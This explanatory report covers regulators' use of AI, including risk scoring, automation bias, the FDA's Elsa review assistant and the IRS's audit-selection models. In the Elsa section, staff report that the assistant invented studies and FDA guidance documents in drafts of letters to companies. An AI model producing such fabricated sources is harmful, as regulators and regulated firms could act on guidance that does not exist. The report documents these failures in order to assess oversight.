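# How regulators use AI in their own review, inspection and enforcement work

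## What regulators hand to AI, and why it matters who checks

A regulator is a public body that checks whether others follow rules. Regulators license medicines, supervise banks, audit tax returns and inspect factories, and a benefit agency does similar work when it checks what claimants have told it. All have used computers for decades. More recently, they have begun to hand AI steps that used to need a trained person's judgement, such as reading an application, picking the next factory to visit or drafting the letter that opens a case.

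Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for the systems that do this. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report to the body that advises US federal agencies on procedure, deliberately defines AI broadly as any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. In Karanicolas's view, rules about AI should address its effects, which depend little on the technique. Since autumn 2026, US federal agencies have used "super intelligence" (SI) for the same thing, so a search of American documents needs both terms.

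### The chain of regulatory work

Regulatory work starts with intake, when applications, tax returns, complaints and accident reports arrive. Staff review the evidence in them. No agency can check everybody, so somebody chooses targets, and inspectors or auditors then visit the site or go through the books. An official decides whether the firm or person broke a rule, and sets a penalty if so. The loser can appeal, usually to the agency first and then to a tribunal or court. Not every agency does every step; a drug reviewer, for example, doesn't need to choose targets because the companies come to the agency.

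An error at one step in this chain affects the next. If a model wrongly marks a tax return as suspicious, an audit follows, and the taxpayer spends weeks finding receipts even if the auditor eventually accepts the return. A wrong decision does more damage, and only an appeal can then correct it, which works for people who understand what happened to them and can afford to contest it.

### Five degrees of delegation

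Delegation means handing a step of this work to a machine. The machine may find material, summarise it, rank cases, recommend an action or decide.

Denmark's product safety authority uses an AI tool called SAFE to search the web for dangerous products on sale in 16 European countries. The tool uses image and text recognition to do a job that staff used to do by hand, according to *AI in regulatory design and delivery*, a survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Officials can check only the products that SAFE finds, not those it misses.

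Summarising hands a little more to AI, because every summary leaves something out. Graham (2026) reported in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, who audits the department's hospitals and clinics, uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses from inspections.

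The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a model to rank firms that produce large quantities of hazardous waste for inspection. According to the National Law Review, the EPA trained the model on past compliance data, and it is the only AI system now in use at the agency that the EPA classes as "high-impact", the federal label for AI that can seriously affect people's rights or safety.

The EPA is also preparing a tool that would search documents, photos and videos for violations of lead paint rules, and it intends to have AI draft enforcement actions as well. A finished draft is effectively a recommendation, because the official who receives it now needs a reason to change it rather than a reason to write one.

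Germany's Federal Statistical Office is developing a system in which AI would decide some matters on its own. The office estimates what draft laws will cost the people and firms that must comply. Under the plan that the OECD describes, a model predicts whether the cost will be low or high, then AI works out the low ones and people work out the high ones. Nobody loses a licence over such an estimate, but because the model also sorts the cases, a high cost that it mistakes for a low one would never reach a person.

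How far regulators should delegate to AI is partly an empirical question. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Analysts were randomly assigned to receive lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. Separately, some cases came with a suggested completion date. Replacing the managers' lists with the algorithm's cut timely completion by 5 percentage points, while suggesting a date raised it by about 4. The experiment covered a back-office task at a single agency, and it measured punctuality, which is little evidence of whether the analysts reached the right answer.

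### Three kinds of system and their errors

*Fixed-rule automation* applies an instruction that a person wrote, such as "send a letter if the income on a claim is lower than the employer's figure." Anyone with access can read the rule, and the same facts always produce the same result. If the rule is wrong, though, it is wrong for everyone it applies to, and mistakes can accumulate quickly.

*Risk scoring* ranks people, firms or filings by their estimated chance of a breach. Often the software derives the scoring rule from patterns in past cases, and no one writes it. The Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), guidance from the New Zealand government to its own regulators, calls such systems predictive AI and warns that they tend to repeat and amplify whatever was unfair or inconsistent in earlier decisions. The typical error is therefore a skewed ranking. Inspection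 records make this worse because an agency mostly knows about breaches at the places it inspected. If inspectors spent ten years visiting one industry, the data will be full of that industry's violations, and the model will rank it as high-risk, leading to more inspections there.

The old method of choosing targets may be no better. In the Italian province of Trento, the agency that pays farmers for looking after land used machine learning to test its existing inspection criteria, and then revised them. The OECD reports that the new criteria were significantly more effective at finding non-compliance, but it helped design them, so its assessment is not independent.

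Any ranking makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 firms, 200 of which are breaking a rule, and a model flags 500 firms, including 150 of the offenders. The model has caught three quarters of the offenders, which is far better than chance, but 350 of the firms it flagged, or 70%, did nothing wrong. Those 350 are false positives, and the 50 offenders it missed are false negatives. Flagging more firms would reduce the false negatives but add false positives. Whether 350 false positives are tolerable depends on what a flag leads to, since answering a question burdens a firm much less than having a payment frozen. Inspectors discover false positives when they visit the flagged firms, but they will not discover false negatives unless the agency also inspects some firms at random.

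*Generative AI* produces text, code or images. In regulators' offices it mostly means large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Their typical error is a fluent false statement, or "hallucination", such as a reference to a study that does not exist. One remedy is to have the model base its answers on trusted documents. At one member of the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary grouping of four regulators, the system searches an index of approved documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's instructions. DRCF (2026) found that this reduces inaccuracies but cannot eliminate them.

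Language models can also use tools to carry out tasks with several steps, which is known as agentic AI. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has built an agent that goes through online purchases as a shopper would, looking for practices such as drip pricing, where a site shows a low price and adds compulsory fees before checkout. The authority has since opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to a hundred more. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British financial firms, piloted a similar tool to find websites that make it hard to cancel a service. The models worked through many sites quickly but misread some pages, and the pilot's conclusion was that human review was still essential. DRCF gives no error rate for either tool.

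### Human review, automation bias and deskilling

When asked about mistakes, nearly every agency offers human review as a safeguard, meaning that a person checks the machine's output before it takes effect. The Ministry for Regulation wants human review wherever the consequences are serious, as in licensing and enforcement. It says the reviewer must understand the system well enough to doubt it and be able to defend the decision without citing the output. Karanicolas calls the "human in the loop" an unsatisfactory safeguard because review of automated decisions is not always meaningful.

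One reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the reviewer has to answer for the result.

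Professionals can also be worse at correcting a mistake when they think AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers were told that the mark came from a colleague, and the rest that it came from an AI grader. The mark was always wrong, because the exercise deserved either an 8 or a 2. When the proposed mark was too low, teachers who were told it came from AI gave marks 22% further from the fair one than teachers who were told it came from a colleague. When it was too high, the supposed source made no measurable difference.

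For a regulator, the harsh error is the worrying one because it resembles a wrongful penalty. The setting was artificial (an online survey with no real pupils), but in one respect the reviewers had an easier task than an inspector looking at a risk score. Each exercise came with a list of which answers were right and wrong, so reviewers could work out the fair mark from it, while the inspector has no comparable guide.

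Deskilling is a slower problem: people who let a machine do a task may lose the ability to do it, or to notice when the machine has done it badly. The most direct evidence comes from medicine, and it conflicts. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study the review *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses, followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI in colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the two groups of patients may have differed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that other measures, such as the number of adenomas per procedure, did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

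*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) then tested this more directly in Norway. The study tracked 13 doctors over 5,013 procedures, before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations at the start and 27.2% at the end, a difference well within what chance would produce.

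Aviation may be the better guide to office work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats it as the best-established case. Automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and work out what to do next, which are close to the skills an auditor needs. None of this research measured regulators' staff, so deskilling in their offices remains a reasonable but unquantified fear.

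### Why regulators adopt AI anyway

Regulators most often turn to AI because they have too much work for too few people. The OECD describes them as under pressure to do more with fewer resources. Advisers at New Zealand's Department of Conservation had to search statutory documents hundreds of pages long, many of them scans, while applications waited. They now ask an AI assistant, which cites the passages it relies on. Financial supervisors find it hard to hire, as PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reported, and the banks they police are building AI agents too. The public also has these tools, and *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* collected 84 potential cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of AI increasing demand on public services, mostly because language models make text easy to write.

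US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). These figures cover all federal work, not just regulation, and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) put the number deployed or piloted at 1,818. Adoption looks lower in New Zealand, where the Ministry for Regulation cites a 2025 census of public servants in which 67% had never tried AI for work.

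When regulators adopt AI because of staff cuts, they also have fewer people to check it. The US tax authority's list of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. GAO's audit for Congress, *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), found that the agency's research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI in 2025, and that the agency had no plan to fill the skills gaps. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop is "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas attached conditions, including minimal privileges for AI agents and continuous monitoring, and a customs official at the same event favoured keeping people in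 the loop. Rojas was talking about IT systems, not penalties or licences, but staff shortages also limit how much AI work an enforcement office can check.

### What sets a regulator apart

Regulators face the same pressures as many companies and buy the same software, but differ from them first in having legal power over people. Someone who dislikes a tax authority's chatbot can't switch to another authority, as they could with a bank. That power comes with a duty to give reasons. In New Zealand, people can ask a public body how it reached a decision that affects them, and the Ministry for Regulation stresses that this right still applies when AI influenced the result. The official whom the law authorises remains responsible, regardless of the vendor's contract.

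A regulator also limits what others may do, and their work increasingly involves AI. If it delegates its own judgement to AI, it may be less able to limit delegation by others. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, observed that the agency is adopting an AI assistant called Elsa for its own reviewers while it works out what good practice with AI should be. If its reviewers came to rely on Elsa too heavily to notice its mistakes, it is unclear what authority or expertise the agency would have to tell a manufacturer to keep a competent person in charge.

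The current cases come from several areas of regulators' work: drug review, the choice of tax audits, the supervision of financial firms, and the drafting of rules and reading of public comments. They are weighted towards the United States, where federal agencies must keep lists of their AI uses and publish part of them, which gives outsiders something to examine. This report also covers two older cases, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved little or no modern AI, because they show how automated enforcement gets corrected and how long that takes. Both can be followed from the first wrong demands for money to the official inquiries and repayments. The newer systems are too recent to have such a record.

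## The US Food and Drug Administration's review assistant

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and medical devices can be sold in the United States, and it inspects the factories that make them. Since June 2025 its staff have had Elsa, an AI chatbot that reads, summarises and drafts documents. At first, reviewers had to find the documents themselves and load them into Elsa. In May 2026 the agency began connecting Elsa to its own files, so that Elsa can find evidence as well as summarise it.

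### The pilot and the launch

On 8 May 2025 the FDA announced that it had completed its first pilot of generative AI for scientific reviewers. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, ordered all the agency's centres to start using the technology at once and to finish integrating it by 30 June. The only evidence in the announcement was a testimonial from Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in the drug centre, who said that AI had cut some review tasks from three days to minutes. The agency did not say how many reviewers took part, which tasks they tried or how often the output was wrong. The law firm King & Spalding said in a briefing, *FDA Announces Completion of AI-Assisted Scientific Review Pilot*, that it was also unclear whether the tool would "forget" earlier applications that might bias the review of a later one.

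The FDA launched Elsa on 2 June, four weeks ahead of that deadline. The agency listed uses including summarising adverse events (reports of harm to people who used a product), comparing product labels and writing code for databases. It said staff were already using Elsa to speed up the review of clinical trial plans and to pick high-priority targets for inspection.

Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, trace Elsa to an earlier chatbot at the drug centre called CDER-GPT and name the consultancy Deloitte as its builder. Elsa's language model was Anthropic's Claude. Elsa ran in a part of Amazon's cloud that hosts sensitive government data, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025), and the FDA promised the model would not train on data companies submit.

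The FDA launched Elsa after the health department, of which it is part, had dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and begun to rehire some of them in May. Athni warns that sudden cuts like these could leave the agency without enough people to verify what Elsa produces.

### What staff reported in 2025

Within days, employees described mixed results. Several officials spoke anonymously to Al-Faruque (2025) for *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*. When two of them asked Elsa who ran the agency, it named Robert Califf, Makary's predecessor. It also named a chief counsel who had left in 2021. The model's knowledge cutoff was April 2024, as stated in Elsa's disclaimer.

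A reviewer in the same article had a better experience. The reviewer uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them, had it compare them with international standards, then checked the answers and found two minor mistakes. The reviewer thought Elsa did well because it worked from the uploaded documents and not from memory.

In July CNN reported on interviews with six current and former employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three had found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes, but three said it made up studies. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one employee said. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa to other large language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. Makary responded that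 nobody at the agency had to use AI, NBC Palm Springs (2025) reported.

NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'* also reported that month that a reviewer had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies because it invented FDA guidance documents. One was plausible enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. If such a letter had gone out, a company might have changed a trial to follow guidance that did not exist. Another employee asked Elsa for a link to a passage of law and got a broken one. The health department replied that all language models hallucinate and that the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

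These accounts come from perhaps a dozen anonymous people, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate. Most of the reported errors arose when Elsa was working without a document, and the best result came from a reviewer who supplied one. In July 2025 Elsa could not retrieve documents itself. The reviewer told NOTUS that the FDA had kept it out of agency files because of patient privacy concerns and did not want Anthropic's engineers to see the files.

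### Agents and a forced change of model

On 1 December 2025 the FDA gave all employees agentic tools for voluntary use. It suggested using them for managing meetings, premarket reviews, "review validation", safety monitoring after approval, and inspections. It also invited staff to spend two months building their own agents and to demonstrate them in January. The agency did not explain what review validation meant. If an agent checks a review that Elsa helped write, and both run on the same model, the agent could easily miss Elsa's mistakes.

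Three months later, the FDA lost access to the model. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026. The order followed a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Agencies had six months to remove the tools, according to FedScoop, but the health department disabled Claude for its employees the following Monday. In NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*, an FDA employee said the decision, if confirmed, would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

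That may have been too pessimistic. Google's Gemini was already available inside Elsa, and internal messages said that it would become the main model. Still, Chew and Yang argue that replacing Claude involved much more than switching models, because Elsa's developers had tuned its document search and prepared instructions to Claude's behaviour, and the FDA needed to rebuild and retest that setup. They also see a legal risk for reviews that were under way during the change. If Claude summarised one part of an application and Gemini another, the official record might contain inconsistent analysis, which someone could use to challenge the decision in court.

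Chew and Yang, who advise companies that deal with the FDA, wrote in March, while the change was under way, so they list risks rather than observed failures. The health department had not answered questions about the effect on the FDA's work when Fierce Biotech published *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. By May, Elsa was running in Google's cloud. The FDA's announcement of the new version did not mention the change of model or any test comparing the two.

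### A device review before and after HALO

On 6 May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0. Staff could now build custom agents, generate documents and charts, search web content and turn scanned pages into searchable text. On the same day the agency announced HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), a platform that merges more than 40 separate systems for applications and other submissions. Walsh described how the two work together, saying that staff used to bring data to Elsa and that Elsa now "sits on top of our data".

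Athni illustrates the difference with a hypothetical review of a new surgical implant that needs premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route for devices. The reviewer needs evidence from earlier submissions in the agency's files, clearances of similar devices already on the market, the results of the main clinical trial, and reports of injuries and malfunctions in the FDA's MAUDE database.

Before HALO, the reviewer opened each system, searched it and read enough to decide which documents mattered. Elsa could help only after that. The reviewer uploaded the chosen files, asked for a summary and compared it with the originals. This was slow, but by the end the reviewer knew which documents the summary was based on and so what it should include.

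With HALO connected, the reviewer can start by asking Elsa a question, such as whether similar implants have broken inside patients. Software searches the different collections and selects material that seems relevant, and the model writes an answer from it. The reviewer then checks the answer against its sources. The reviewer no longer has to do all the searching and sorting first, and Athni suggests that patients might get important devices sooner as a result.

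It also creates errors that are harder to see. Suppose MAUDE holds 40 reports of a wire breaking in similar implants, but ten of them mention only a "loss of signal" because hospitals and manufacturers describe problems in their own words. If the search returns only the other 30, the summary could describe every one of them accurately and still leave out a quarter of the failures. A reviewer who checks each sentence against its source would find nothing wrong. To discover the gap, the reviewer would have to search again by some other method, which is the work HALO was meant to save.

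People miss documents too, especially when they have to look through dozens of systems, and some old scans were never searchable. HALO may well find evidence that a tired reviewer would have overlooked. It should also reduce invented answers, if the 2025 reports are a guide, because the model will more often have a real document to work from. The FDA could test whether HALO misses more than reviewers did by running both searches on a sample of past applications, but its announcement gives no such comparison.

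The FDA instead offers an assurance that its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Reviewers can reasonably be expected to do this for a summary of three uploaded files. It is much harder when the inputs come from a search of 40 systems and nobody has listed what the search left out. Athni adds that a retrieval error can now spread through a whole review, because later steps build on earlier answers, and that finding and fixing such errors could make reviews longer.

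It is unclear how far reviewers already work this way. In the pilot announcement, the FDA promised a system connected to its internal data platforms by the end of June 2025. In May 2026, ten months after that deadline, it said only that it had begun to integrate Elsa with HALO. Sridhar Mantha, then acting chief information officer, told a conference that the platform brings together data from all the centres but keeps it "compartmentalized and segmented by center" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*). This separation protects confidential files, but it might also prevent someone reviewing a device that releases a drug from seeing a relevant file on that drug.

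Companies worry about confidentiality for another reason. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, a law firm's briefing, refers to the firm's earlier question about whether Elsa would have to forget one company's application before reviewing another's. The FDA says the model does not train on submitted data. But a model can use a file without training on it if a search supplies the text, and the FDA's answer does not specify which companies' files a search may return during a competitor's review.

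### Choosing which factories to inspect

The FDA has said much less about AI in inspections. It said in its launch announcement that staff were using Elsa to identify high-priority inspection targets. The agency's drug centre has for years ranked factories with its own risk-scoring model, whose published factors include the kind of product, the number of patients exposed to it, the factory's past inspections and the time since the last one. The FDA has not explained in its announcements about Elsa whether the tool's output feeds into this score, replaces part of it or only helps staff read the files.

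In May 2026, Makary told a conference that AI was helping to identify low-risk facilities for a pilot of one-day inspections, Hogan Lovells reported. The dangerous mistake is to rate a high-risk factory as low-risk, because investigators then have only one day to notice. The FDA has not said whether it also gives full inspections to a random share of the factories that AI rated low-risk, which would reveal such mistakes.

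Accounts conflict on the use of AI during inspections. Steven Musser, a senior official for food, said at the same conference that he did not yet see how AI would help, because an inspector would struggle to absorb the information during a visit. He thought it better suited to spotting odd patterns in imports and in adulteration for profit, as when a supplier secretly substitutes a cheaper ingredient. A month later, in Pharmaceutical Online's *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities*, the consultant David Elder wrote that the agency had begun to use AI before and during certain inspections. Elder expects investigators to load a company's complaints, records of failed tests and manufacturing changes into Elsa, combine them with the FDA's own data, and ask it to find connections nobody had noticed. The output would be a lead to follow up and not itself establish a violation.

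Musser was speaking about food and Elder mainly about medical products, which may explain the difference. Elder also sells advice on preparing for inspections, and much of the column is openly a forecast, so it is unwise to treat it as a description of FDA practice.

### Does Elsa save time?

Most of the FDA's figures measure how many people use AI. In December 2025 the agency said, citing internal data, that more than 70% of staff had voluntarily used Elsa. In April 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a congressional committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools. These figures do not show growth, because the first covers all staff but only Elsa, while the second covers only reviewers but any AI tool. Neither separates people who rely on AI every day from people who tried it once. Makary told CNN in 2025 that most staff used Elsa for "organization abilities"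 such as finding studies and summarising meetings.

There is less evidence that the tool saves time. Besides Liu's testimonial, there is Makary's statement in a launch video that a reviewer had cut a job from two or three days to six minutes. Neither official said whether the shorter time included checking the result, which could be most of the work because the tool has a record of making up references.

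The agency has given one figure for how much AI improves a whole process. Tiffany Branch, who runs an administrative office there, said that AI lets staff handle freedom of information requests 85% more efficiently than by hand. The FDA receives 12,000 such requests a year, and the number is growing by 20% annually, so any real gain matters. Her claim could mean that each request takes 85% less time, which would let the same staff answer almost seven times as many, or that staff answer 85% more requests in the same time, which is less than a twofold gain. Handling these requests is clerical work compared with judging whether a drug is safe.

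The FDA's announcements, from the pilot to Elsa 4.0, contain no evaluation of the assistant. They give no error rate, no change in review times and no count of mistakes that reviewers caught. The overall speed of approvals would not show whether Elsa helped either, because the agency lost thousands of people just before introducing it. Fierce Biotech noted in March 2026 that there had been multiple delays in drug reviews during Trump's second term. Elsa may have prevented worse delays or made no difference.

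The FDA could test Elsa properly without much difficulty. It could randomly assign parts of applications to reviewers with and without Elsa, much as Peru's environmental agency did with its lists of cases, and time the whole job, including verification. It could also plant errors in the material and count how many each group found.

### New leaders and empty desks

Makary left in the same month that Elsa 4.0 was released. Walsh and Mantha, the two officials who had coordinated the original rollout, had also left by July, when Bilodeau (2026) reviewed the FDA's AI work in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* The FDA had reported 148% more AI uses in 2025 than in 2024, but Tala Fakhouri, who used to work on AI policy there, said it was now unclear who led or governed the agency-wide effort. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, said that AI remained a top priority.

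On 8 September the health department, HHS, filled part of the gap by naming Jared Seehafer as the FDA's first deputy commissioner for technology and AI. Seehafer had joined as an adviser in August 2025 after working in investment and running a company that makes quality management software, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* (2026). The department's description of the job covers strategy and priorities but does not mention testing Elsa. In August, Trump had nominated Heidi Overton, a White House aide, as the next commissioner, but the Senate had not yet voted when pharmaphorum's *FDA makes acting CDER, CBER chiefs permanent* appeared in September.

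The FDA was still short of staff after all of these changes, with more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

### The test for companies

Companies use AI in the evidence they send to the FDA, for example to predict which patients will suffer a side effect. Officials said in June 2026 that they were seeing more submissions that combine AI with data from outside clinical trials, according to *DIA*, a RAPS conference report. The agency set out its expectations for such models in a January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. Such guidance is not legally binding, and a final version may change the details.

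The draft sets out steps for judging whether a model is credible for a particular job. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. It then rates the risk, which depends on how much the answer relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Next it writes a plan for testing the model, carries out the plan, records the results and any departures from the plan, and judges whether the model is good enough. In one example, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone determines which patients can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation. The risk is high, so the company needs strong evidence that the model works.

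This test applies to companies, and the FDA has not said that it tests Elsa in a similar way. A reasonable defence is that the draft exempts AI that only makes work more efficient, such as software that helps a company write its submission, if it does not affect patient safety or the reliability of a study. Much of Elsa's work, including meeting notes and database code, would qualify for the same exemption. FDA officials also say that their approach is "human in the lead" and that AI makes no regulatory decisions today, although they would not rule it out in future.

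The defence is weaker for other uses. Elsa summarises adverse events to help reviewers assess a product's safety, and with HALO it can determine which evidence they see first. By the draft's own reasoning, a wrong decision about an implant has serious consequences, which leaves the question of how much the reviewer relies on the assistant. That reliance would vary between reviewers and would probably increase when the office is short of staff. The FDA would ask a company in this position for test results, but for Elsa it has published a disclaimer and an assurance that people check the output.

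The draft expects companies to monitor a model after they start using it, and to retest it if a change might affect its performance. A company that replaced Claude with Gemini in the middle of a study, because of a political dispute it had no part in, would have to show that its results still held. Federal rules on high-impact AI also place some duties on agencies, but the FDA's announcements about Elsa do not mention them, and the agency has not published the kind of retest for its own change of model that it would expect from a company.

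## The US tax authority's AI for choosing audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects federal taxes in the United States. It audits well under 1% of the returns it receives, so its choice of returns matters a great deal. It has to find taxpayers who hide income, whereas companies that need a drug approved come to the regulator themselves. The IRS has scored returns by computer since 1969 and has been adding machine-learning models since about 2017. Much more is known about these models than about Elsa because two watchdogs have audited them: the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS from inside the Treasury.

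### From tax return to audit

Computers first use fixed rules to compare each return with what employers, banks and others have told the IRS about the same person. If a bank reported $900 of interest and the return shows none, the IRS can send a letter proposing a correction without opening an audit. Matching can't find income that nobody else reported, such as a shop's cash takings.

The IRS then scores returns for risk. For individuals, the established score is the Discriminant Index Function (DIF), a formula the IRS derives from its National Research Program, which audits a representative random sample of returns. Returns with the highest DIF scores go forward first.

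Employees used to decide what to check in a high-scoring return by reading it, and different employees reached different answers on the same returns. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025) describes the model that replaced this process. The model estimates each line of a return from the other lines, then scores the line by how far the reported figure is from the estimate. If a decorator claims $25,000 for travel and the model's estimate is $4,000, travel ranks near the top of the list of issues to check. An examiner receives the top three issues and can ignore them or add others.

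The IRS adopted this model after a controlled pilot compared it with manual sorting. The change let the agency move 14 employees to audit work, where it estimates they could bring in an extra $26.1 million a year. That estimate measures the value of having 14 more auditors, so it would be the same even if the model sorted only as well as the people it replaced.

Most audits follow a review by an official. GAO found that in most of the IRS's compliance systems, AI supplies a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to act on it. To guard against automation bias, the IRS hides the model's scores from employees who review the returns it chooses for corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million.

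GAO found two IRS fraud systems that act without prior human review. One pauses a refund when a return looks like identity theft, and an employee examines the case afterwards. The other decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had previously flagged for possible identity theft. The IRS can easily reverse a pause, but a family that needs the refund for rent goes without it while waiting for the review.

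If the case goes ahead, an auditor asks for records and either proposes a different tax bill, which the taxpayer can appeal, or closes the case with "no change". The result can then become training data for a model, as an example of a return that turned out to be wrong or right. DIF depends on such examples, but the newer models mostly don't use them, for reasons that TIGTA has questioned.

### Where to set the threshold

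To use risk scores to flag tax returns, the agency must pick a threshold and flag the returns that score above it. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50,000 of 1,000,000 returns (5%) are seriously wrong. A model flags 80% of these, but also mistakenly flags 10% of the other 950,000. It therefore flags 40,000 returns correctly and 95,000 wrongly. Only about 30% of the flagged returns are seriously wrong, although this is still six times the rate from picking returns at random.

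The same model would give different results with a stricter or looser threshold, perhaps like these (also invented):

| Threshold | Wrong returns caught | Correct returns flagged | Flags that are right | Wrong returns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15,000 | 4,750 | 76% | 35,000 |
| Middle | 40,000 | 95,000 | 30% | 10,000 |
| Loose | 47,500 | 285,000 | 14% | 2,500 |

To choose between them, the agency should look at what each change adds. Say an audit costs $1,500 in staff time and trouble to the taxpayer, and finding a seriously wrong return brings in $8,000. Moving from strict to middle adds 115,250 audits, which cost $173 million and recover $200 million, so it is worth doing. Moving from middle to loose adds 197,500 audits, which cost $296 million and recover $60 million. (This leaves out deterrence, since people who expect audits are more likely to report honestly.)

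In practice, the number of auditors often determines which threshold an agency uses. An agency that can do only 20,000 audits will need the strict threshold, even though the middle one would pay for itself. A system that freezes refunds automatically also needs a stricter threshold than one that sends cases to an official, who can quickly discard the weak ones.

The threshold must also suit the group of taxpayers. If only 1% of the returns were seriously wrong, the model in the example would flag 8,000 returns correctly and 99,000 incorrectly. More than nine in ten flags would be mistakes, even though the model would be just as able to tell good returns from bad.

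### What the model is told to find

The choice of target, meaning what a model predicts, can matter as much as the threshold. In January 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, a team of academics and Treasury economists, published *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so the team used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each person was Black. They checked the method against North Carolina voter records, which include race, and applied it to about 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits.

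The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The range is wide because the estimates infer race from names and addresses, which are an imperfect guide. Most of the gap came from the IRS auditing Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-paid workers, more often than other claimants.

To find the cause, the researchers used the random research audits to simulate other ways of selecting returns. A model built to find the largest amounts of unpaid tax would not have selected Black taxpayers at a higher rate. The disparity appeared when a model was built to avoid no-change audits, or to find wrongly claimed credits while ignoring other unpaid tax. Mistakes in credit claims are common and easy to establish by post, while a business owner's hidden income may be much larger but takes a skilled auditor to prove. A model built to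 find small amounts that are easy to prove therefore selects poorer people more often. It can do this without data on race, unlike the Dutch benefit authorities' risk model, which used nationality as an input.

In May 2023 Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the Senate that the agency's early research supported the finding. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially cut mail audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and several other credits, and would test changes to how it selects audits. The study's data are more than ten years old, so they cannot show whom the IRS audits today. GAO published a report on fairness in these audits in 2024. According to GAO, by December 2025 the IRS had carried out two of the 16 recommendations made in that report and two other reports on tax enforcement.

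The IRS faces a related choice with a newer model for selecting individual returns. TIGTA reports that in a pilot, the model would have raised more tax per hour of audit work than the existing method but also led to more no-change audits. The extra tax comes from people who owe it, while the extra no-change audits burden people who may have done nothing wrong. Werfel had told Congress in 2024 that AI could reduce no-change audits, and an earlier Treasury instruction not to raise audit rates for households with incomes under $400,000 also limited what the model could do. Ranking these aims is a policy decision, and by early 2025 management had not decided whether to deploy the model.

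### The inspector general's audits

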